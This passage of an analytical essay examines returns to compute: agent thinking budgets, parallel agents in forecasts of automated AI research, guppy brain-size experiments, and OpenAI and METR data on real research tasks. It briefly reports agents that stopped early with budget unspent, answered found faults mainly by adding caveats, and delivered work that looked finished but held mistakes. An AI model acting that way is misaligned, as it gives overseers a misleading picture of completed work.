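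Lim and colleagues then copied one run per benchmark partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific strategy. With the same remaining time, the redirected copies beat the original runs on all three benchmarks, by as much as 17 points on GSM8K. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its plan every time. These cases show that an agent can devote a large budget to refining one approach when it is capable of a better one. They don't show that switching usually helps, because the researchers chose both the moment and the new strategy.

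In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found better returns when they tested the choice of experiments separately. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI agent always does the programming. The research is limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. If a model matches the best human expert's score in half the processor time, its compute multiplier is 2.

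Claude Opus 5 attempted six of the tasks at four levels of thinking, and its compute multiplier rose with each increase. At the top level, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results, decided what would make it abandon an experiment, and searched the research literature more widely.

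That last step made the model 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and raised the total cost by 53%. The implied elasticity of about 0.8 would be an unusually good return, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be negative or more than proportionate. The rise across all four levels is better evidence than the size of the last step.

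Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Jaffe and Sherburn made the model think specifically about what to do next, while the agents in the other study could use extra tokens for almost anything and mostly used them to improve the current plan. The studies also used different versions of Claude. More thinking can improve the choice of experiments, but an agent given more tokens won't necessarily use them for that.

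The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of scale. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the human expert have doubled only about every 15 months. When scores rise slowly with processor time, a small improvement in the score is equivalent to a large saving in compute. For example, if the score grew as compute to the power 0.2, a score 10% higher would take 1.6 times the processor time.

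### More agents at once

A user can run many agents at once instead of letting one think for longer. In a follow-up essay, Naam argues that this mostly helps with speed. A hundred agents can finish a hundred separate jobs about a hundred times as fast as one. But in the experiments he reviews, adding agents did much less to make harder problems solvable, and the gains sometimes stopped.

This matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research, because they often assume that running more copies brings large benefits. Naam describes a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect, with software progress becoming about 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. But a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli used for Anthropic, gives labour an exponent of 0.55. With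 many agents, these assumptions lead to very different forecasts.

| Assumption | Exponent | Gain from 100 times the labour | Gain from a billion times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.38 | about 570 times | about 2.6 trillion times |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 100 times | 1 billion times |
| Greenblatt | 0.55 | about 13 times | about 90,000 times |

Naam thinks the best evidence on large groups of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. If so, adding agents would help far less than even the lowest row suggests. But the forecasts are about how fast a whole field progresses, and a field has many separate problems to work on, while Naam's main concern is whether a larger group can solve a problem that a smaller one can't. He also says the experiments are imperfect and he would like more data.

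A simple calculation shows why copies of one model might stop helping. Suppose N agents each estimate some quantity, and a user takes the average. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, the average is as accurate as one based on

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. With no correlation, 100 agents are worth 100. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 9, and a billion agents are worth 10. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share many of its mistakes. Giving them different information or different methods would lower the correlation and raise the limit.

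This limit applies to pooled opinions, but not when a verifier can recognise one correct answer among many wrong ones, because then the group needs only one success. Even so, adding agents won't help if they all keep trying the same few ideas.

Time is another constraint. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer research run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round. If a project needs ten experiments, each based on the result of the one before, a thousand agents can't finish it in the time one experiment takes.

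The most dramatic example of a large group of agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence that a large group of agents can solve at least one extremely hard problem. It doesn't show how much the size of the group contributed. Testing that would require giving the same problem to 100 agents and to 1,000, with the same model and enough time.

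Naam doubts that parallel agents will produce the new concepts that he thinks runaway self-improvement would require. Jaffe and Sherburn's results give his view some support. They classified 540 solutions that AI models submitted to their research tasks, and none contained a component that was entirely new to the literature. But none of the human experts' solutions did either, so the result may reflect the limits of what anyone can invent in 40 hours of processor time more than a weakness specific to AI.

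There are two further reasons for caution about his conclusion. Methods for coordinating agents are new and may improve. Human organisations get more out of large groups by giving people different roles, dividing up the work and having some criticise others, and developers have barely begun to apply these methods to AI. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to estimate how quickly people get better at using a lot of research effort at once, as well as how quickly the amount of effort grows. The paper still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion in technology, but describes the usual case for predicting its date as incomplete.

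The blogger Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, suggests that if the underlying models keep improving at their present rate, it may not matter much whether running more copies of them helps.

### What $220,000 bought on Erdős problems

Returns are hard to measure at the limit of what a system can do. For example, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed it to spend up to $300 on each. It solved two. It reportedly solved five across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total.

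The first round cost at most 68 × $300, or $20,400. The $220,000 total is more than ten times as much and produced 2.5 times as many solutions. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 0.4 or less. If the $220,000 includes the first round, the three additional solutions cost at least $66,000 each, compared with at most about $10,000 for each of the first two.

However, these two results don't reliably show how the number of solutions grows with compute. The $300 is an upper limit, and some problems may have cost much less. The $220,000 covers separate attempts, which may not have used the same instructions, tools or time limits, so better methods may explain some of the extra solutions. The dollar figures also depend on prices, not just on the amount of computation.

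The counts are also very small. A system that solves 2 problems out of 68 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. A round that produced two solutions could easily have produced none or five at the same cost. Once a system has solved the problems that are easiest for it, the remaining ones are harder on average, so the cost of the next solution tends to rise even if nothing else changes. A better experiment would run the same system on the whole set several times each at $30, $300 and $3,000 a problem, changing nothing else.

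### Features that go with a gain

Few experiments change one feature of a task while keeping the rest the same. Jaffe and Sherburn came close when they hid the scoring method on four of their research tasks. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Losing clear feedback therefore had about the same effect as losing half of the processor time, or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

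Both models built their own tests to replace the missing feedback. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, but scores on that part were often poor predictors of the real score. More compute can therefore still help without a verifier if the system can build a good substitute, but a bad substitute can misdirect it.

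Feedback has to be clear, but it also has to show whether the work is improving. The agents training a small model for the AIME exam could measure every version, but the score was nearly always zero or one problem out of 30, so they had very little indication of which changes were helping. On GSM8K, scores had plenty of room to rise or fall, and the same agents could tell a slightly better version from a slightly worse one.

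Longer thinking also helps more when the system already has the facts it needs or can get them easily. A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but in AutumnBench the agent has to discover the rules by acting. Exploring for longer doesn't help if the agent never tries the actions that would reveal those rules.

Randomness seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 17 of the 43 AutumnBench worlds, the same action can have different results, yet the models scored higher in these worlds than in the others. People did about equally well in both kinds.

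## Brain size and survival in animals

Evolution offers a separate test of whether more computation makes an agent more successful in its environment. An animal computes with its brain, and its success is its fitness, the number of surviving young it leaves. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a larger brain raises fitness only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it uses.

### Guppies with larger brains

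The most direct evidence comes from guppies, small freshwater fish that breed quickly. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) started with 225 breeding pairs in three separate populations. They let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and weighed their brains. In each population, they bred one line from the young of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the young of the 20% with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9% between the two kinds of line, while body size was the same.

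The researchers then taught some females that food was always next to a card with two symbols, and others that it was always next to a card with four. When they showed the cards without food, large-brained females chose the correct side more often. But Scientific American reported that large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and 19% fewer young. In later work, the researchers put the reduction in young at about 15%.

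Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the number test measured learning. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, for example, or might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that every fish ate during training, because it got no other food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference. They also found no clear difference in appetite, but they tested only 24 fish, too few to detect a small difference. A later experiment is better evidence of learning because it didn't use food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female.

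*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on whether better learning helps fish survive. The researchers built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies, to every stream. They then counted the survivors each week for another 13 weeks.

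In a second experiment, reported in *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) removed the danger by keeping 60 guppies in separate tanks with plenty of food until they died.

| Result | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Average lifespan without predators | 1,274 days | 1,044 days |

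Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive the predator than small-brained females. Their brains were 9–14% larger, so the elasticity of survival with respect to brain size was roughly 1.1 to 1.6, which is more than proportionate. The exact value means little, because the gap between the groups depends on how long the predator stays. The 4,800 fish also came from only six lines, so they provide much less evidence than 4,800 independent samples would.

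One likely reason for the females' advantage is that they took fewer risks. Guppies often approach a predator to inspect it. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females, but not large-brained males, spent less time inspecting a model predator. Males in the large-brained lines are also more colourful, which may have made them easier for the cichlids to see and cancelled any benefit of a larger brain. The survival experiment didn't test this explanation.

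If a large-brained female is 15% more likely to survive but has 15% fewer young, her fitness is roughly 0.98 times that of a small-brained female (1.15 × 0.85). Without predators, she does worse than the small-brained female because she has fewer young and a shorter life.

Extra brain tissue can be useful even when its net effect is near zero. Natural selection tends to push brain size towards the point where the benefits of a little more tissue equal the drawbacks. Near that point, a small change in either direction barely affects fitness, even if the benefits and drawbacks are both large. Biologists therefore have to measure the two separately, as they did in these experiments.

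### Conflicting results

Later work on guppies and predators has had inconsistent results. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies* reports another experiment in which predation affected only females, but the effect depended on body size. Among large females, the survivors had relatively larger brains than fish that had not faced predators, while among small females the survivors had relatively smaller ones.

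Studies of wild guppies disagree too. Some have found larger brains where there are more predators, some smaller brains, and some no difference. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* (Kotrschal, Deacon and colleagues, 2017) compared 16 populations and found larger brains where there were more predatory prawns. The link with pike cichlids, the predators in the stream experiment, was weaker and not statistically clear.

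Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases in relative brain size*, studied the brains of guppies that biologists had moved from a stream with many predators to four streams with fewer. The researchers expected brains to shrink, because a large brain would no longer help fish escape predators. After eight or nine years, perhaps 15 generations, brains were about 12% larger in two of the new populations. A 6% increase in the third was not statistically clear, and the fourth hadn't changed. The researchers suspect that food was abundant while the new populations were still small, so large brains were easier to sustain for a time. They call this explanation highly speculative.

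Guppies with slightly larger brains are also limited in what they can learn. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females to find food under either a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Within each round, large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better memory for the old colour. But neither group learned that the colours kept switching, which would have let them adapt faster each time. If that skill needs a much larger brain, a 15% difference may be too small to affect it.

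Better learning may not help an animal survive. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer in the wild. Zimmer (2004), in *When It Pays To Be Dumb*, describes relatives of the guppy in Panama that live above waterfalls, where there are no predators. In mazes that rewarded only finding food, they found it twice as fast as fish from below the falls. The researchers' explanation is that the fish from above can concentrate on food, while those from below have to explore their surroundings for predators and hiding places.

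### Scarce food and unfamiliar places

In fruit flies, scarce food can change the value of learning. For *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept flies for 51 generations in conditions meant to favour learning. As Zimmer describes it, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple, one of which was coated with a bitter chemical. The researchers later removed the chemical and bred from the flies that still avoided the fruit that had been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit each generation, so a fixed dislike of either fruit would not have helped.

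In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that the larvae of fruit flies that had become better learners competed less well for limited food. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) also suggests a trade-off, since flies that had adapted to poor food had become worse at learning.

The size of this disadvantage varies between species. In *What are the costs of learning?*, wasps bred for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. Their learning ability declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that it had a small disadvantage. Neither the fly nor the wasp experiments selected for brain size, so they are evidence about the disadvantages of learning rather than of more computation.

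Larger brains seem to help most when animals face unfamiliar conditions. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) examined 645 attempts to introduce 195 bird species outside their native ranges. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the effort put into each introduction. Sol and colleagues attribute these species' success to their tendency to invent new ways of feeding and behaving.

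Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found a similar pattern for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food there is too scarce to support a large brain. An earlier study of introduced fish found no link between brain size and success. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* also found no link among parrots in the United States, where the only clear factor was how long ago a species had arrived. That analysis was simple, and parrots may differ too little in brain size for it to reveal an effect.

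Comparisons between species are weaker evidence of cause than breeding experiments. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) studied more than 1,200 species and found larger brains where conditions vary more over time. Changeable conditions may have favoured larger brains, or birds that already had large brains may have been better able to move into such places.

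Together, the studies suggest that extra brain tissue is most valuable when an animal has new problems to solve or predators to avoid, and enough food to sustain it. This fits the view that the value of compute depends on the task environment, although the failed predictions about wild guppies show how hard it is to tell in advance which environments will favour larger brains.

### The growth of the human brain

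Isler and van Schaik write in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that the human brain is about three times as large as those of the great apes. According to Lefebvre (2012), brains in the human lineage grew dramatically over the past three million years, and evidence of important new skills increased over the same period.

Yudkowsky takes this long expansion as evidence that returns to cognitive investment did not fall steeply. If each addition to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, natural selection should soon have stopped favouring larger brains.

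The weakness in this argument is that brain growth also depends on costs. Suppose the benefit of a brain of size B grows only logarithmically, as b × ln B, while its cost grows in proportion to its size, as c × B. An extra unit of brain then adds b/B in benefit and c in cost. These are equal when

B = b/c.

Selection stops enlarging the brain at that point, although a larger brain would still think better. But if each unit of brain needs only a third of the resources to support, the size that selection favors triples. A threefold expansion is therefore compatible with logarithmic returns, as long as brains came to need fewer resources per unit or thinking became more valuable.

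The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel regards the human brain as an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain. She argues in Aldhouse's *Does Brain Size Matter?* that great apes can't eat enough to fuel a larger brain, and that cooking may have removed this limit for humans by letting them get more energy from food. Isler and van Schaik similarly suggest that differences in brain size among living primates may mostly reflect how well each species avoids the drawbacks of a large brain.

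A defender of Yudkowsky's reading could reply that a rise in b, the value of thinking, supports his case. Once early humans had tools and language, extra intelligence had more uses, so each improvement could make the next one more valuable. Fossils show how large skulls were, but we can't easily use them to separate this effect from the effect of food becoming easier to get.

Critics also question how much of human success came from individual brains. Human brains were already about their present size 100,000 years ago, but as recently as 12,000 years ago there were probably only a few million people. There are now more than eight billion, with no increase in brain size. Language let people keep and combine discoveries, and larger populations made more of them. If one person in a thousand makes a useful discovery, a group of 50 will usually go many generations without one, while a connected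 population of a million will make about a thousand in a single generation.

This is strong evidence against crediting all of modern technology to a threefold increase in brain size. But culture doesn't replace brains entirely. Apes brought up by people don't learn to speak or do arithmetic, so some change in the brain had to come first. That change may have been in organisation as much as in size, which would make it closer to a better algorithm than to more compute.

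### From brains to computers

Brain size is a fair but rough measure of computation among similar animals. The guppy lines that Boussard and colleagues used differed by about 15% in brain size and about 12% in number of neurons. But Mitchell and colleagues note that neuron density varies considerably between individual guppies and seems to evolve independently of brain size. Two brains of the same size can therefore differ in computing power.

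Comparisons between species are less reliable, because brains differ in organisation as well as size. Most of these studies also measure brain size relative to body size. A goose has a larger brain than a sparrow and probably does more computation in total, but its brain can still be small relative to its body. This problem doesn't arise in the guppies, because the large-brained and small-brained lines have bodies of the same size.

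A larger brain is most like a larger AI model, which does more arithmetic both when it learns and when it acts, and not much like the same model given longer to think. The differences in brain size between the guppy lines are also tiny by AI standards. A tenfold increase in compute equals about 20 successive increases of 12%, and the guppy experiments don't show whether the benefit of the first increase would continue through the other 19.

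Brains and computers both use energy that could go to something else. But a larger brain can also mean a smaller gut, a shorter life or fewer offspring, and can make an animal easier for predators to see. Many young animals must also find the energy for their brains while they are still growing. Buying more chips for a model has none of these drawbacks, so the size at which natural selection stopped enlarging brains is a poor guide to how much compute is worth buying. The benefits of larger brains are a better guide, and they depended on the animal having a problem to solve.

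## Whether gains on tests carry over into real work

AI developers mostly score their systems on tests that stand in for the work they want done. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, but the time horizon is still measured on a set of test tasks. In a 2025 post about the same research, under the same title, METR noted that AI systems of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

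In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at tasks from their own researchers. These tasks involve the vague requests and broken tools of real work, so the figures are more realistic than test scores but harder to interpret.

### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

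| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | multiplied by 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | multiplied by 3.6 |

At that pace, the odds of success double every four to five months.

OpenAI had explained its basic method in a September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent reviewed the tasks and classified them as successes or failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and counted only those whose real outcome it could establish. It updated the method for the November report.

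Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The human times are also estimates, whereas METR times people on many of its test tasks.

The September figures counted a task as a success even if a researcher stepped in to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Rates of success without help vary widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, give more of the breakdown.

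| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Some of these categories may overlap, and some probably involve longer tasks than others. Even so, a simple rule about verifiers would not predict this order. A computer can test serving code and time how fast it runs, yet agents fail at it three times out of four. Such code has to work inside a large existing system, so a test of one part may miss a fault that appears only when the whole system runs.

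The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If the routine share of delegated tasks rises from 50% to 80%, the overall success rate rises from 40% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time, which would make progress look slower than it was.

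### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Those six and nine hours are Naam's estimates, not direct measurements. The METR chart he uses reaches four hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he estimates the horizon from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five more points double it. Against the four hours that METR measured, the gap is 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google. That comparison understates the gap, though, because the companies were using newer models than the one METR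 tested.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It uses the times of generally skilled people, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1. This could account for most of the difference, though Naam, who acknowledges the problem, points out that it can't account for all of it.

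Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment matters much more at 80% success than at 50%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent barely reaches 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so some adjustment is fair for measuring what agents can do. The unadjusted figure is better for an employer who wants to know how much work will get done, because real work includes unclear requests. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two companies' figures may not be directly comparable.

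Naam makes a similar comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. He says it overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. He notes that the group had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones, and has since updated its forecasts.

### Fast and slow progress in the same data

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every four months, as METR's did, they would reach today's benchmark estimates in about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

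This seems to contradict OpenAI's own figures, in which the odds of success on long tasks roughly tripled between March and October. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. It uses 2.8 hours as the typical length of the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, with an S-curve drawn through the two success rates for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
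|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Success rose more on the longer tasks, so the October curve falls more gently as tasks get longer. As a result, the task length at which the success rate is 50% increased a lot, but the length at which it is 80% barely changed.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI's version of the capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, or about 9.6 points in seven months. By Naam's rule of thumb, horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold in those seven months. Growth in the 50% horizon came fairly close to this, but growth in the 80% horizon fell far short.

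Small changes in the results can greatly change the 80% figures, because they extend a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed only 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, more than double the actual estimate, even though the agents had done worse. Naam is right that reliable work may be improving slowly, but we can't tell how slowly from these two groups of tasks.

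Which horizon matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, delegating saves about 21 minutes on average at a 23% success rate. At 46% it saves about 63 minutes, so doubling the success rate roughly triples the time saved. But if checking takes an hour and a half, delegating loses time on average even at 46%. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

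### From more code to more finished software

A completed task is still only one part of a project. As in Thorstad's example, the parts that can't speed up limit how much faster the whole gets, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If agents make a share f of the work s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If half of a job becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times as fast.

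| Share of the job that speeds up | Whole job when that share is 10 times as fast | When it is 100 times as fast | When it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

In the second row, the first tenfold gain makes the job 82% faster, and the next makes it only 9% faster. After the first gain, the faster half takes up only about a tenth of the remaining time, so speeding it up further saves little. An owner who bought more compute for the agents would see sharply diminishing returns, even though the agents were still getting faster at their own work.

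Studies of software developers also show larger gains in activity than in results. In July 2026, He et al. reported that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers usually review before accepting, had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

If Amdahl's law explained the whole difference, writing code would account for about 36% of the work behind a release, because making that share 2.8 times as fast would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. That share is believable, since someone also has to decide what to build, test it and approve its release. But agents may also raise activity without saving time, by splitting work into more, smaller changes or producing code that developers later throw away. A release can also contain more improvements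 than before, so counting releases could understate the gain.

Review can hold up a project even when every change is good. If a team can review 100 changes a week and agents raise the number submitted from 90 to 180, the team still accepts at most 100, and the backlog grows by 80 a week. Using more compute to write code would only lengthen the queue. The same compute might help a great deal if agents could do some of the reviewing.

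Amdahl's law assumes that the slow parts of a process stay slow, but at OpenAI some of them have become faster. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance declined during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

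OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than any published measure of its results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) puts the start of this 11-fold increase in May. The median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 or more.

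The gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own index compares with 14 points a year for the frontier as a whole on Epoch AI's version. OpenAI's models do better on OpenAI's version, so the small difference may not be real. The OpenAI figure also covers many months before agents came into heavy use, and new research takes time to reach a finished model, so it is too early to conclude that the extra agent work achieved little.

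In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. When a separate question asked how much of the team's headcount they would give up, the median answer was 40%. The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, gives rough estimates of the benefit from these answers. Losing 30% of compute would slow progress by about 15%, so agents worth that much must raise the pace by at least 17%. The headcount answer implies an increase of about 32%.

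Both are well below the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic that METR reported from heavily redacted evidence. Their accuracy also depends on the formula and the answers to a hypothetical question. Still, they suggest that a researcher can find agents extremely useful without the whole research process becoming several times faster. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

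### Choosing what to work on

Planning makes up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write. According to Infobae, people supplied all the ideas that researchers named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

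Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) updated the organization's time horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

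How bad the first result is depends on how many of a colleague's proposals the same staff would have accepted. But that result still supports Naam's point about selection. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on those tasks by reinforcement learning. Models may therefore improve faster on such tests than on the rest of the job.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding experiment, in which agents were given whole research projects. Researchers gave them the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days to answer them, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

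The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early because the data was poor or artificial. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model-use budget unspent, though they had been encouraged to use it. A larger budget would not have helped, because the agents had no good plan for using the one they had.

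Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The study is better evidence of how the agents failed than of how often they will fail.

METR has also compared human and AI effort by cost. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person becomes better value than the agent.

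METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Starting in May 2024, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed had taken about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

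The best two agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent was cheaper than people only for small improvements. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and if it includes earlier gains that were easier to find, the next 1% would have cost people more too. Newer models may do better. But the speedrun measures success exactly and automatically, so unclear feedback can't explain why the agents gained so little from a larger budget.

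### What ten times the compute saves a professional

None of these studies isolates the effect of compute on real work, because the models, the tools and the choice of tasks all changed together. The economist Ali Merali's experiments come closest. He gave professionals models trained with different amounts of compute and measured how long the professionals took to finish realistic tasks.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with no model. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut their time per task by 12.3% and raised the grades of their translations by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1%, which is an elasticity of about 0.065 with respect to compute. If the trend continued, halving the time per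 task would take nearly 200,000 times the compute.

Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much speed from extra compute as higher-skilled ones. A strong translator may already write a good sentence about as quickly as they can check one from a model.

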